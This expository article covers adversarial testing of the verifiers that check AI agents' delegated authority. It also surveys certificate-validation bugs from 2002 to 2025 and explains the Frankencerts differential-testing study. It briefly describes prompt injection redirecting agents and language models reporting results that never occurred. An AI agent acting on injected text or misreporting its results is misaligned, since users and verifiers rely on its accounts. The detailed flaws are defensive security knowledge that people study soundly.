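# Adversarial testing of the verifiers that gate AI agent actions

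## What a verifier of agent actions checks and how it can fail

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on a person's behalf by buying goods, sending messages, deleting files, or asking another agent to do part of the work. A shop or bank that receives a request from an agent has to decide whether the person permitted the action. The agent's own claim is weak evidence, because text hidden in a web page or an email can redirect the agent (an attack called prompt injection), and language models sometimes report results that never occurred. Designers therefore leave the decision to ordinary deterministic software called a verifier. It checks a credential (signed data stating who may do what) or a record, and accepts or rejects it before anything relies on it. Adversarial testing means giving a verifier inputs that a dishonest party might construct and checking whether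 it still answers correctly.

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one shop before Friday. The agent passes part of that authority to a second agent, which may spend up to $80 at the same shop before Thursday. The second agent tries to make a $75 purchase there and presents two credentials, one from the user to the first agent and one from the first agent to the second. These credentials form a delegation chain, a series in which each holder passes some or all of its authority to the next. The shop's verifier must accept or reject the purchase.

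Ghosh (2026) works through a similar case in *PCM*, a protocol for messages between agents, in which a person approves refunds of up to $200 on one order and an agent then requests $120. The second agent is the newer part of the problem. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for agent payments, does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

### The checks in order

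Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, an individual draft and not an adopted internet standard, sets out eight steps for a verifier that works offline and denies on the first failure. The verifier must first parse the bytes it received into fields such as amount, shop and expiry. Two parsers can read the same bytes differently. If the amount field appears twice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last, so the software that checks the limit may use a different amount from the software that charges the card. Asor requires the verifier to reject repeated field names, numbers that are not finite, and any credential whose bytes differ from the single standard form of its content. Canonicalization means rewriting data into one standard form before hashing, signing or comparing it. Ghosh found the same problem with host names and command lines,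 and chose strict readings that treat a claim as unproven when common parsers disagree.

Next the verifier arranges the credentials into a chain that starts from a key it already trusts. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, calls this key the trust anchor. In the example, it might be the key of the user's bank. The shop must have chosen the key beforehand, because nothing inside the chain can create that trust. In Asor's design, each child credential carries a hash (a short fingerprint) of its parent's exact signed content, so nobody can move the second agent's credential under a parent with broader permissions. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the number of links doesn't exceed the maximum depth set in the root credential.

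The verifier also checks signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the credential and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content was permissible. As Gabbay (2026) puts it in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, signatures authenticate origin. If the first agent signs a credential for $500, the signature is valid whether or not that amount is permitted.

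The rule that authority may only shrink stops the $500 credential. Asor counts a child's authority *C* as lying within its parent's authority *P* only if *P* covers every operation in *C*, every limit in *P* reappears in *C* at least as tightly, and *C* neither expires later nor allows a deeper chain. If the parent has a maximum of $200, a child's maximum of $80 passes, but a child with no maximum fails because a missing maximum means no limit. Ghosh states the rule as set inclusion, Sat(*C*) ⊆ Sat(*P*), where Sat(*X*) is the set of requests that satisfy the limits *X*. Because inclusion is transitive, the verifier need only check that each credential fits inside the one before it to establish that the last fits inside the first.

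That argument depends on how a design represents "no limit". *NostrAgent* (2026), another delegation scheme, also compares adjacent credentials, but it treats an empty list of resources as "unrestricted". Because an empty set is a subset of every set, an unrestricted credential can follow a restricted one, and it places no limit on the credential after it. *NostrAgent* notes that such a chain does not preserve the earlier restrictions. Ghosh's verifier tests the request against every grant in the chain, not just the last. This step is redundant in theory if narrowing works, but it would matter a good deal in a case like this one.

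Every credential in the chain must be valid at the moment of the check. A deadline such as "before Friday" must first be converted to an exact instant in a stated time zone, and designs differ on which clock to use. Asor uses the current time at the verifier. Ghosh compares the expiry with a timestamp that a trusted signing service put on the message, so that an audit months later reaches the same answer.

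The verifier must also check who is presenting the credential and to whom. The credential names the second agent's key, and the agent proves that it holds this key by signing the request, so someone who copied the credential but lacks the key fails this check. The shop must then confirm that it is the intended recipient. Replay means presenting a valid credential again, or presenting it where its issuer did not mean it to be used. Checking the recipient catches a credential presented to the wrong shop, but catching repeated use requires a record of earlier uses. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each credential a budget of calls, and a gateway checks the remaining budget before allowing a call.

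If the user meant the $200 limit as a total, the verifier must also remember earlier purchases. Otherwise, two baskets of $150 each would pass, even though the agent has spent $300. Delegation makes the total harder to track. Under Asor's rules, the first agent still holds its own $200 credential after passing on $80, and the format doesn't limit how many child credentials one parent may create. Each credential can therefore be correct while the total exceeds what the user allowed. Asor leaves limiting the total to whatever infrastructure issues the credentials.

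The user may also withdraw permission after granting it. Asor has the verifier check a cached list of revoked credentials, so a newly revoked credential still passes until the cache refreshes. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) relies on tokens that expire in less than an hour and leaves revocation to a later version. Ghosh's protocol also has no revocation, but it limits a root grant to 24 hours.

Last, the verifier compares the credential with the action, a $75 purchase from this shop. A request can pass every earlier check and still fail this one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that neither an established identity nor a delegated authority implies that a specific request is authorized, since that also depends on the resource, the context, the policy version and the time. If the verifier does not understand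 a limit, it cannot tell whether the basket complies. Asor requires denial in that case, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* likewise treats an unknown constraint as failing.

Published protocols run these checks in different orders. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records which human authorized a delegation chain, has seven steps: version, expiry, root signature, gaps or duplicates in the sequence, the signature on each hop, maximum length, and session. It checks expiry before any signature, and none of its steps compares scope between hops. If every check must pass, the order alone cannot change whether the verifier accepts, but it can change the reason the verifier reports and what it has already recorded when it stops. For example, a verifier that marks a credential as used before checking which shop it was meant for wastes a use if the shop is wrong. Ghosh's algorithm leaves the replay memory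 unchanged in that case.

### What a check of the record adds

After the purchase, the shop, the bank or an auditor may check again using a record of what was done, such as a receipt (a signed record that an action was authorized or carried out). While the earlier check established that the agent was allowed to buy the basket, this one can establish that the actual purchase matched the approved one. In an AP2 dispute, for example, the checker recomputes the hash of the checkout and confirms that the receipt refers to the same approval. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat the gap between the request a system authorizes and the action it then executes as an open problem.

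How reliable this check is depends on who wrote the record. Ghosh's protocol counts a claim as proven only if a party outside the agent's control recorded the event; the agent's own report is not enough. Even a sound record shows only that something happened, not that its result still holds. Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. The verifier accepted 10 of the false messages, and in all 10 the sender cited a software test that had passed before a code change made it fail. The sender also chooses which records to disclose, so the check cannot prove that something did not happen.

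### The likeness to X.509, and where it ends

Web browsers have done a similar job for decades. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate in the X.509 format, which ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) issued the certificate, and a higher CA may have certified that CA, forming a chain. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the standard also known as RFC 5280, defines how to validate the chain. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues) gives a small example: a root CA, an "Enterprise CA" that may certify only names under enterprise.com, and a certificate for www.enterprise.com. The table compares the parts of such a chain with the $200 example.

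| Part of an X.509 chain | What it does | Nearest counterpart in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Holds the key of a CA that the browser already trusts | The key that the shop trusts |
| Intermediate certificate | Lets a lower CA issue certificates | The first agent's credential |
| Leaf certificate | Names the website itself | The second agent's credential |
| CA bit | Marks a certificate whose holder may issue others | Permission to delegate |
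| Path length | Caps the number of intermediates that may follow | Maximum depth of delegation |
| Name constraints | Limit the names in certificates further down | The limit to one shop |
| Key usage | Lists the purposes the key may serve | The permitted operation, here a purchase |
| Critical extension | Forces rejection if the software does not recognise it | An unknown limit, which means denial |

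Under the standard, the verifier carries a running set of permitted names down the chain and intersects it with each new constraint, rather than comparing neighbours, so the set can only shrink. In Cooper's example, intersecting example.com with foo.example.com leaves foo.example.com, while intersecting example.com with example.net leaves nothing. An intermediate that adds no constraint leaves the set unchanged, which avoids the gap that *NostrAgent* reports.

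Unlike a website certificate, which any number of browsers can validate without using it up, an agent's credential may cap an amount, name an action and its arguments, and allow a fixed number of uses. Suresh and Gao explain that the signature protects the fixed claims, and the gateway combines them with current state, such as revocation and the remaining budget. X.509 validation also depends on state, namely the date and the revocation list, but it has no counter that falls with each use. A verifier may be right to accept an agent's credential at noon and reject it a minute later, so a stored test has to include the verifier's state as well as the input.

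### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can fail in two ways. It can accept an invalid input (a false accept), which threatens security, as when the shop charges the user for a $300 basket. It can also reject a valid input (a false reject), which breaks service, as when the shop turns away the $75 basket.

Ordinary use exposes false rejects far more often than false accepts. Nearly all everyday traffic comes from honest parties whose software made the credential properly. If the verifier wrongly refuses one, a purchase fails and somebody complains. A false accept requires an invalid credential, which honest users seldom produce. When the verifier accepts one, the sale goes through and nobody sees an error message.

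Tests drawn from normal use also don't show whether a verifier rejects invalid credentials, because a verifier that accepted everything would pass a suite of valid ones. Brubaker and colleagues found that six widely used certificate libraries each shipped with 9 to 64 test certificates, which differed mostly in algorithms and key sizes. They thought a handful of valid certificates was unlikely to reveal a missing check.

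### Why testing is hard

The obvious remedy is to test the verifier with invalid credentials, but useful ones are hard to make. Random bytes almost never parse, so the verifier rejects them before it reaches its later checks. A useful input is valid in every respect but one. For example, the credentials might be correctly encoded, linked, signed and in date, but the second allows more than the first. Writing such inputs by hand is slow, and people tend to miss the odd combinations that an attacker would look for. Brubaker and colleagues used a program to recombine parts of real certificates into what they called frankencerts.

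To judge whether a verifier should have accepted an input, a tester must know the right answer for that input. The source of that answer is called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Labelling millions of certificates by hand is impractical, and a program that labelled them would itself be a certificate validator with its own bugs. Testers can instead use four other sources.

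The easiest way to check an implementation's answers is to compare them with those of other implementations. Differential testing gives the same input to several implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of error. An input, or class of inputs, on which they disagree is called a discrepancy. If four libraries reject a chain and a fifth accepts it, the disagreement is worth investigating, though the majority may be wrong and the standard may leave the point open. The method cannot detect an error when all the implementations give the same wrong answer. Ghosh's two independently written verifiers returned the same verdict on all 926 messages, including the 10 they wrongly accepted, so comparing them would not have revealed those 10 errors.

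A tester can work out the expected answer for an input directly from a rule in the written standard, then store the two together as a test vector. A conformance suite is a fixed set of vectors that an implementation must answer correctly. Ghosh pairs each rule for grant chains with at least one named vector. This method works only where the standard is definite. Cooper makes support for some extensions optional, so two programs may handle the same certificate differently and both conform.

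A reference implementation is a program that everyone agrees to treat as correct. It gives an immediate answer for any input, but its accidental behavior can become part of the rules. An early draft of Ghosh's protocol classified tools using one implementation's policy files, so installing a new file changed the verdict on messages already sent. Ghosh then froze the classification table and published it as part of the protocol.

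A formal model is a mathematical statement of the rules, precise enough that a computer can derive the answer or someone can prove that a property always holds. This removes the vagueness of prose, but someone still has to choose what the model includes. Gabbay notes that a certificate of validity for a formal specification does not prove that the specification is the right one. If a model of the $200 example checked each basket but kept no running total, it would approve both $150 purchases, and so would a verifier that matched it exactly.

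## Certificate-validation bugs from 2002 to the present

Programs have validated X.509 certificates since the 1990s, and the bugs disclosed since 2002 form the longest public record of how verifiers fail. Most of the bugs described here were false accepts. All now have patches, but some survived for years in software that millions of people used daily.

### The missing CA-bit check in Windows (2002)

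A certificate's Basic Constraints field contains the path-length limit and the CA bit, which is false in an ordinary website's certificate. Microsoft (2002) disclosed in September of that year that CryptoAPI, the Windows component that validated certificates for many programs, did not check this field. The holder of any ordinary certificate could therefore act as a CA and issue certificates that Windows would accept. Brubaker and colleagues credit the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike with demonstrating the flaw. The affected versions included Windows 98, so the flaw had probably existed for about four years.

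According to Microsoft's bulletin, several of its Macintosh programs had their own certificate code, unrelated to CryptoAPI, that lacked the same check, so comparing the two would have shown no disagreement. Windows did evaluate the field correctly in at least one situation, when a certificate carried certain policy information. To the best of Microsoft's knowledge, commercial CAs' software-signing certificates carried that information, so a tester who tried only those certificates would have concluded that the check worked.

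The repair took fourteen months. The first patch made validation stricter, and within days Microsoft found that it rejected one of the company's own certificates, used to identify tested hardware. Patched computers wrongly reported new hardware as untested and sometimes would not install it. A second patch in November 2002 fixed this false rejection. It also closed a related vulnerability in Windows 98 and NT 4.0 that the first patch had missed and that could give an attacker control of the machine. In November 2003 Microsoft issued another patch for Windows 2000 because installing a particular version of Internet Explorer could remove the fix, a problem that only a test repeated after later installations could have caught.

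### Names cut short at a null character (2009)

Programs written in C usually treat a null character, a byte with the value zero, as the end of a piece of text. X.509 instead stores the length of each name, so a name can contain a null in the middle. Mozilla (2009) announced that CAs and browsers were reading such names differently. Most CAs checked who owned the domain after the null, while most browsers compared only the part before it with the site's address. A CA could therefore in good faith issue a certificate that browsers accepted for somebody else's site.

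Both sides had done all their checks, but on different text. Marlinspike and Dan Kaminsky, of the security firm IOActive, reported the problem independently. Marlinspike also pointed out that Firefox relied on the same validation to protect its security updates.

The null character was one of several cases. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) showed that when a certificate listed more than one name, one library returned only the first, another trusted only the last, and a third trusted them all. Sassaman (2011) reported in *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman* that the main affected parties fixed most of these encoding problems before the public talk in 2009. He thought that the method mattered more than the findings and that more such bugs remained to be found.

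Later measurements support that expectation. In *Systematic Parsing of X.509*, Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi (2018) wrote a formal grammar for certificates, generated a parser from it, and ran the parser on 11 million certificates from web servers, finding 21.5% of them malformed. Seven widely used libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of the malformed certificates, or roughly a quarter to a half. Most of these presumably came from honest but careless issuers, but Barenghi and colleagues used one of the flaws to impersonate a site successfully against two libraries. They blame handwritten parsers, and note that the well-known X.509 failures they review did not come from weak cryptography.

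In *ParsEval*, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2024) ran six parsers on about 187 million real certificates and found fundamental differences between them. Programs can therefore still disagree about certificates that nobody designed to confuse them. The researchers tested only parsing, not chain validation, so these differences do not establish that a forged certificate would be accepted.

### The same omission in Apple's iOS (2011)

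Nine years after Microsoft's disclosure, analysts found that iOS lacked the same check and did not verify Basic Constraints anywhere in the chain. Recurity Labs' *CVE-2011-0228 iOS certificate chain validation issue in handling of X.509 certificates* (2011) recounts that they looked for the flaw after a colleague suggested, during a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, that Apple might have repeated an old mistake. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.)

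Apple credited Gregor Kopf of Recurity Labs and Paul Kehrer of the security company Trustwave with finding the bug. *Regression Workaround for TWSL2011-007*, by Kehrer's team at Trustwave SpiderLabs, describes it as essentially the same as the one from 2002. Apple listed iOS 3.0 to 4.3.4 as affected, so the fault was at least two years old.

A single stored test that put an ordinary certificate in the position of an issuer would have exposed both bugs. Apple did not catch the second bug even though the first was known, perhaps partly because of how vendors describe their bugs. Apple's advisory mentions only a "certificate chain validation issue". *CVE-2011-0228 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), names the missing check, and a developer elsewhere would need that name to write a test.

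### Applications that misused sound libraries (2012)

A correct library does not protect a program that calls it incorrectly. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev and colleagues (2012) examined non-browser software that made secure connections, including the toolkits that online shops used to connect to Amazon's and PayPal's payment services. They put an impostor server between each program and its real destination. The impostor presented either a certificate that no CA had signed or a genuine certificate for a different site. Many programs accepted one or both.

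Most of these faults concerned the host name. Brubaker and colleagues describe the study as focused mainly on host-name checks in applications, transport libraries and web-services middleware, a level above the code that validates the certificate chain. Some libraries relied on the calling program to compare the host name with the certificate, and the program did not do so.

One of the study's examples involves curl, a library for transferring data. Setting its host-name option to 2 required the certificate to match the site, while setting it to 1 required only that the certificate contain some name. Programmers who wanted the check on wrote "true", which their language converted to 1, so they weakened the check instead. The bug was in the calling program, but Georgiev and colleagues put much of the blame on interfaces that made such errors easy, and curl's developers later removed that meaning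 of 1.

Testing the library cannot find this kind of bug, because the library behaves as documented. Finding it requires testing the finished application.

### A skipped check and a misread error (2014)

Early in 2014 two more failures became public within two weeks of each other. In both cases the code for the check was there.

Apple's bug concerned the signature a server makes when a connection opens to prove that it holds the key named in its certificate. In *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (ImperialViolet, 2014), Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, traced the fault to one duplicated line. The function ran a series of steps and jumped to the end if any of them failed. A second copy of the jump was outside the condition, so the program always jumped before it reached the signature check. The last step had succeeded, so the function returned success. Brubaker and colleagues note that this was not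 strictly a fault in certificate validation. The certificate chain was genuine and correctly checked, but the program never confirmed that it belonged to the server at the other end.

The bug first appeared on Apple's desktop operating system in version 10.9, about four months before the fix. On the iPhone, it dated back to at least some versions of iOS 6, which Apple first released in 2012. Langley compiled a reduced version of the code with two common compilers and their standard set of warnings, and neither warned about the unreachable lines. One compiler had a warning for unreachable code, but the standard set didn't include it.

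A test could have caught the bug, but Langley thought it would be hard to write. The bug was deep in the opening exchange, so a tester needed a separate implementation of the whole protocol that could deliberately break its rules. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, had such a tool, but Langley could not recall a test there for this case. In his ImperialViolet post, he expressed more confidence in having a colleague review each change.

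GnuTLS, an open-source library that by one estimate 200 to 350 software packages relied on, reported that a certificate was good when validation ran into certain errors, according to Hoger's (2014) entry in Red Hat's bug tracker. This happened because most GnuTLS functions returned a negative number to signal an error, while a few returned true or false. Code that expected true or false received a negative error number and treated it as true, since any number other than zero counts as true, according to Melissa Elliott of the security firm Veracode, quoted by Threatpost.

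Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos, the library's chief developer, had introduced the bug around version 1.0.0, roughly a decade earlier. He also found it, after he noticed some problems while adding features to the validation code and began a full audit. In *gnutls 3.2.12 / GNUTLS-SA-2014-2*, Mavrogiannopoulos (2014) explained that nobody had seen the bug sooner because the faulty lines followed the library's usual error-handling pattern and looked correct unless the reader remembered that this particular function returned true or false. He added that developers seldom changed such a critical part of the code, and so seldom read it.

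Testing had also missed the bug. Before each release, the project ran a suite of certificate chains developed for the US Department of Defense. That suite had missed every earlier flaw in the library's path validation, so the developers had written a second one, which missed this bug too. Mavrogiannopoulos concluded that no certificate validation test could detect the bug and that only an audit could. That goes further than the evidence, because by the same account a specially crafted certificate triggered it. A suite containing that certificate would have caught the bug, but nobody had thought to make one. Another GnuTLS flaw, in the handling of an old certificate version, was found only by testing with randomly assembled certificates.

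### Windows, OpenSSL and Go (2020 to 2025)

In 2020 the US National Security Agency announced that it had found another flaw in CryptoAPI, CVE-2020-0601, which affected Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 and 2019 (*Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers*, 2020). Windows kept a store of trusted root certificates and recognised a root by its public key. An elliptic-curve public key is meaningful only with the parameters of its curve, but Windows did not check that those matched too. Microsoft had released Windows 10 in July 2015, so the flaw may have been four and a half years old. According to Sixteenth Air Force's *A Very Important Patch Tuesday*, the agency reported the flaw to Microsoft and warned that no measure short of the patch was fully reliable.

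OpenSSL, probably the most widely used library of this kind, has an optional strict mode that adds checks to the normal ones. In September 2020 its developers added a check to strict mode that refuses certificates with their own explicit curve parameters. The new check stored its result in the same place as an earlier check, which tested whether each issuer was a CA. When the new check passed, it overwrote the earlier failure. A program that turned on strict mode for more security could therefore lose the check that Microsoft and Apple had once left out. According to OpenSSL's advisory on CVE-2021-3450, engineers at Akamai, a company that delivers web content, discovered the bug, and the project fixed it in March 2021, six months after introducing it. The damage was limited because OpenSSL checks the CA bit again whenever a program states what the certificate is for, as its standard settings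 for secure connections do.

CVE-2022-3602 was a memory error in the verifier rather than a wrong decision about a certificate. OpenSSL 3.0 decoded internationalised email addresses while checking name constraints, and the decoder's length check was off by one. A certificate could make the library write four bytes past the end of its buffer, which might crash the program or, in the worst case, let an attacker run code. The library decoded the address only after verifying the chain's signatures, so an attacker needed a CA to sign the certificate, or a program that continued after verification failed. The flaw lasted about fourteen months, until November 2022. An outside researcher reported it, and an OpenSSL developer studying the report found a second overflow in the same code.

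Memory and resource faults are common in certificate code. Tatschner and colleagues list ten vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2023, of which six are memory or resource faults and four are cases of improper validation. They chose the ten as illustrations, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often each type occurs.

A 2025 bug in the standard library of the programming language Go also involved an option. Go 1.24 added support for certificate policies, labels that state the rules under which a CA issued a certificate. Callers can also tell the library to accept a certificate regardless of its key's intended purpose, but choosing that option disabled the unrelated policy check. Krzysztof Skrzętnicki of Teleport reported the flaw, CVE-2025-22874, and Go's maintainers fixed it in June 2025, four months after version 1.24 came out. It affected only certificate chains that use policies, which are uncommon.

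### The bugs by class

The table groups the bugs by what went wrong in the code. CVE-2022-3602 has its own row because it was a memory error and not a wrong verdict.

| Class | Bug | What went wrong | Time before the fix | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Microsoft CryptoAPI, 2002 | No check of the CA bit | Probably about four years | Outside researcher |
| Missing check | Apple iOS, 2011 | No check of the CA bit | Two years or more | Analysts following a guess; a second finder independently |
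| Missing check | Windows, CVE-2020-0601 | No comparison of curve parameters | Up to four and a half years | National Security Agency |
| Check present but unreachable | Apple, 2014 | A stray jump skipped the signature check | Four months on desktops, longer on phones | Not public |
| Error read as success | GnuTLS, 2014 | An error number counted as "true" | About ten years | Code audit by the bug's own author |
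| Two readings of the same bytes | Null characters in names, 2009 | CAs and browsers checked different parts of a name | Unknown | Two researchers independently |
| Option that weakens a default | OpenSSL, CVE-2021-3450 | A strict-mode check overwrote the CA-bit result | Six months | Engineers at a company using the library |
| Option that weakens a default | Go, CVE-2025-22874 | Accepting any key purpose disabled the policy check | Four months | Outside report |
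| Misuse by the caller | Applications in the 2012 study | Programs skipped or weakened the host-name check | Varied | Connections to an impostor server |
| Memory error inside a check | OpenSSL, CVE-2022-3602 | A length check was wrong by one | Fourteen months | Outside researcher |

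## Frankencerts: random certificates and disagreeing libraries

People found most of the bugs in the table above one at a time. In 2014, Brubaker and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic, automated method for finding such bugs in the software that checks servers' certificates.

The libraries' existing tests used between 9 and 64 certificates each, and covered even less than those counts suggest. Only two of OpenSSL's 44 certificates tested authentication, one for clients and one for servers; the rest tested other functions such as parsing. All 51 of GnuTLS's used version 3 of the X.509 format, so they did not test how the library handled older versions. OpenSSL, MatrixSSL and NSS, the library behind Firefox, had also passed certification under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. But MatrixSSL failed more checks than any other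 library in the study, so FIPS certification was little guide to whether a library validated certificate chains correctly.

### How the generator worked

The researchers first scanned the internet for servers that accept secure web connections and saved the certificate each one presented. They collected 243,246 different certificates from 33,837 issuers. Many were already odd, with almost a quarter expired and 437 labeled version 4, which does not exist.

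The generator then built new certificates from the parts. It took the validity dates from one randomly chosen certificate, the subject's name from another, and so on. Next it added up to ten extensions, the optional fields that hold data such as the CA bit, key usage and name constraints. It chose the extension types at random from all those in the corpus, then chose a value for each at random from the distinct values found in real certificates. A value that occurred once was therefore as likely to be chosen as one that occurred a hundred thousand times. Basic Constraints, for example, appeared in 161,723 certificates but with only 13 distinct values, so drawing values at their natural frequency would mostly have repeated the common ones. The generator also had a 5% chance of flipping the flag that marks each extension as critical.

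For some test certificates, the generator went beyond the corpus by replacing extension values with random data that followed X.509's encoding rules but had no valid meaning. It sometimes included a null character in this data because most of the libraries were written in C and might have the same flaw in handling null characters as in 2009.

The issuer's name and the key were the only fields not chosen at random. The issuer's name had to match the subject of the certificate one level up, because otherwise every implementation failed to follow the chain and checked nothing else. The key had to be new, so that the researchers had its private half and could sign the next certificate with it. A chain contained up to three frankencerts, each correctly signed with the key of the one above. The topmost was signed by a test root that the researchers had installed as trusted on every client.

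The comparison depended on correct signatures. A bad signature gives every library a good reason to reject a certificate, so a library that doesn't check name constraints would reject it too, and its fault would stay hidden. When the signatures are valid, a library can only reject a certificate because of its contents. Testing with valid signatures also matches the danger in practice. CAs issue genuine certificates to strangers every day, and a verifier has to stop the holder of one from doing more than it permits, which Windows failed to do in 2002.

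Brubaker and colleagues judged that symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of specific values to derive the conditions for taking each path, would not scale to this problem. OpenSSL executed about 27.9 million instructions to process their simplest test case, while a small web server in an earlier study that used symbolic methods executed about 247,000 to answer a request. Later work has tested their judgement.

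### From eight million certificates to fifteen causes

The study covered 14 implementations: eight libraries and six browsers. The researchers excluded a ninth library, cryptlib, early on after discovering that it did not verify certificate chains. The place in its code for that check contained only a comment that most users outside web browsing "don't go for the commercial CA racket". Its manual recommended other ways to authenticate a server, such as comparing key fingerprints.

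For each library, the researchers wrote a small client that followed the documentation and sample code as closely as possible, assuming that most application developers would do the same. The client connected to a test server, received a frankencert and recorded whether the library accepted it, along with any error code. A script compared the results and, where they differed, put the certificate in a bucket for that combination of codes. Each bucket counted as one discrepancy. For example, if one client accepted a certificate (code 0), a second rejected it with code 34 and a third rejected it with code 1, the certificate went into bucket 0-34-1.

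The researchers tested 8,127,600 frankencerts. About 0.8% of them (62,022) made the libraries disagree, and these fell into 208 discrepancies. The 62,022 may be an undercount because the script kept at most 512 certificates per bucket. The researchers traced the 208 discrepancies to 15 root causes by manually reading the disagreeing libraries' source code.

The 208 is much larger than the 15 because one fault can produce many discrepancies. Suppose library A never checks key usage. A certificate with the wrong key usage goes into one bucket. If another such certificate also has a garbled extension, A still accepts it, but library C reports the extension error instead of the key usage error. C's error code is now different, so the certificate goes into a second bucket even though A's fault is the same. The 208 is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs the libraries had. The 15 isn't an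 exact count either, because some causes affected several libraries and a few were harmless.

Every disagreement found by differential testing reflects a real difference between programs, and in that sense Brubaker and colleagues are right when they write that the method has no false positives. But some differences are not bugs. For example, a certificate can include an identifier for its issuer's key, and libraries handled mismatches between the identifier and the issuer differently. The researchers classed that difference as benign.

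The test required only a 367-line script and modest computing time. A batch of 200 certificates took 25 seconds, so at that rate three machines would need roughly four days for the full run. More than 99% of the certificates produced no disagreement, which later researchers criticized as wasteful. In recent work, AI agents choose the inputs instead.

### Which libraries failed which checks

Brubaker and colleagues list 16 problems. In ten of them, at least one library accepted a certificate because a check was missing or wrong. The table's last column shows whether any certificate in the corpus of real certificates would have triggered the problem.

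| Check that was missing or wrong | Libraries that failed it | Triggered by a real certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a version 1 certificate as an intermediate CA | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL | No |
| Reject a version 2 certificate as an intermediate CA | MatrixSSL | No |
| Enforce the path length when another intermediate follows | MatrixSSL | No |
| Enforce name constraints | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | No |
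| Confirm that a CA's key may sign certificates | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | No |
| Reject an unknown critical extension | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | No |
| Check the start of the validity period | PolarSSL | Yes |
| Check the expiry in the right time zone | PolarSSL, MatrixSSL | Yes |
| Confirm that the server's key may serve in a secure connection | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | Yes |
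| Confirm that the certificate may identify a server | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | Yes |

MatrixSSL failed nine of the ten, GnuTLS six, CyaSSL five and PolarSSL four. OpenSSL, NSS, the two Java libraries (OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle) and the browsers failed none of them.

Several of these omissions removed the limits that make delegation safe. Without checks on key usage, someone who stole a company's software-signing key could also impersonate its servers. MatrixSSL's failure to check path lengths mattered more because the library was aimed at embedded devices, and Brubaker and colleagues thought the makers of such devices were likely to hold CA certificates with restricted authority.

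Running the same comparison on only the real certificates in the corpus would have exposed just four of the 16 problems, the last four in the table. Brubaker and colleagues conclude that nobody could have discovered most of the problems without frankencerts. This is fair as a comparison with real certificates, but random generation was not necessarily the only way to find them. The standard explicitly states the rules on name constraints, path length and critical extensions, and a person could have written a test for each.

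### The two GnuTLS flags

The subtlest flaw in the study concerns how GnuTLS handles old certificates. X.509 gained extensions only in version 3, so a version 1 certificate has no CA bit to show whether its holder may issue other certificates. The standard requires a verifier to reject such a certificate in a CA's position unless it can confirm in some other way that the holder is a CA. A user's list of trusted roots can provide that confirmation, and some roots on these lists were still version 1, including nine on Mozilla's. GnuTLS's developers therefore meant the library to accept a version 1 root that the user trusted and reject any version 1 intermediate below it.

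An application could control this with three on/off flags. The first allowed version 1 roots, the second allowed version 1 certificates for both roots and intermediates, and the third forbade them for any CA. Only the first was on by default.

An outer function handled the chain as a whole. After accepting the root, it switched off the first flag, with a comment that no version 1 certificate could then exist in the rest of the chain. For each remaining link, it called an inner function that decided whether to check that the issuer was a CA. The inner function ignored the first flag and skipped the check for any version 1 issuer unless the third flag was on, and nothing had turned the third flag on. GnuTLS therefore accepted version 1 certificates anywhere in the chain.

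Each function looks reasonable on its own, and ordinary use would not have revealed the mismatch, because no real chain in the corpus had a version 1 intermediate. Attackers could still have found certificates to exploit it, since the corpus contained 3,307 version 1 certificates that were not self-signed, many of them from trusted issuers. MatrixSSL made the same false accept for a simpler reason, because it checked the CA bit only in version 3 certificates, so comparing just those two libraries would have shown agreement.

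The flaw began when GnuTLS changed a default. Mavrogiannopoulos (2010), in *gnutls 2.11.5*, announced that the library would again allow trusted version 1 CAs unless an application used a new flag, the third of the three. GnuTLS's advisory, which Alpine Linux's *[v2.4] gnutls* (2014) reproduces, describes every version from 2.11.5 onward as affected. According to mancha (2014), in *CVE Request*, the fix came out on 13 February 2014, so the flaw lasted a little over three years. Hoger (2014), in *CVE Request*, noted that GnuTLS versions before 2.7.6 had also accepted version 1 intermediates, because of a different bug. Running one stored test with a version 1 intermediate at each release would have caught both flaws.

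### When most libraries were wrong

In one of the 16 problems, a tester who sided with the majority would have been wrong.

A path length of zero in a CA's certificate means that no further intermediate may follow. Suppose this CA certifies a second CA, whose certificate is the last in the chain and belongs to the server. The standard permits this chain because the last certificate does not count as an intermediate, even if its CA bit is set. The browsers and six of the eight libraries rejected it. Of the two libraries that accepted it, GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly, while MatrixSSL ignored path lengths altogether.

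A majority vote would therefore have wrongly attributed a false accept to the two libraries that were right. Giving more weight to libraries with good records would not have helped, since these two had the worst records in the study.

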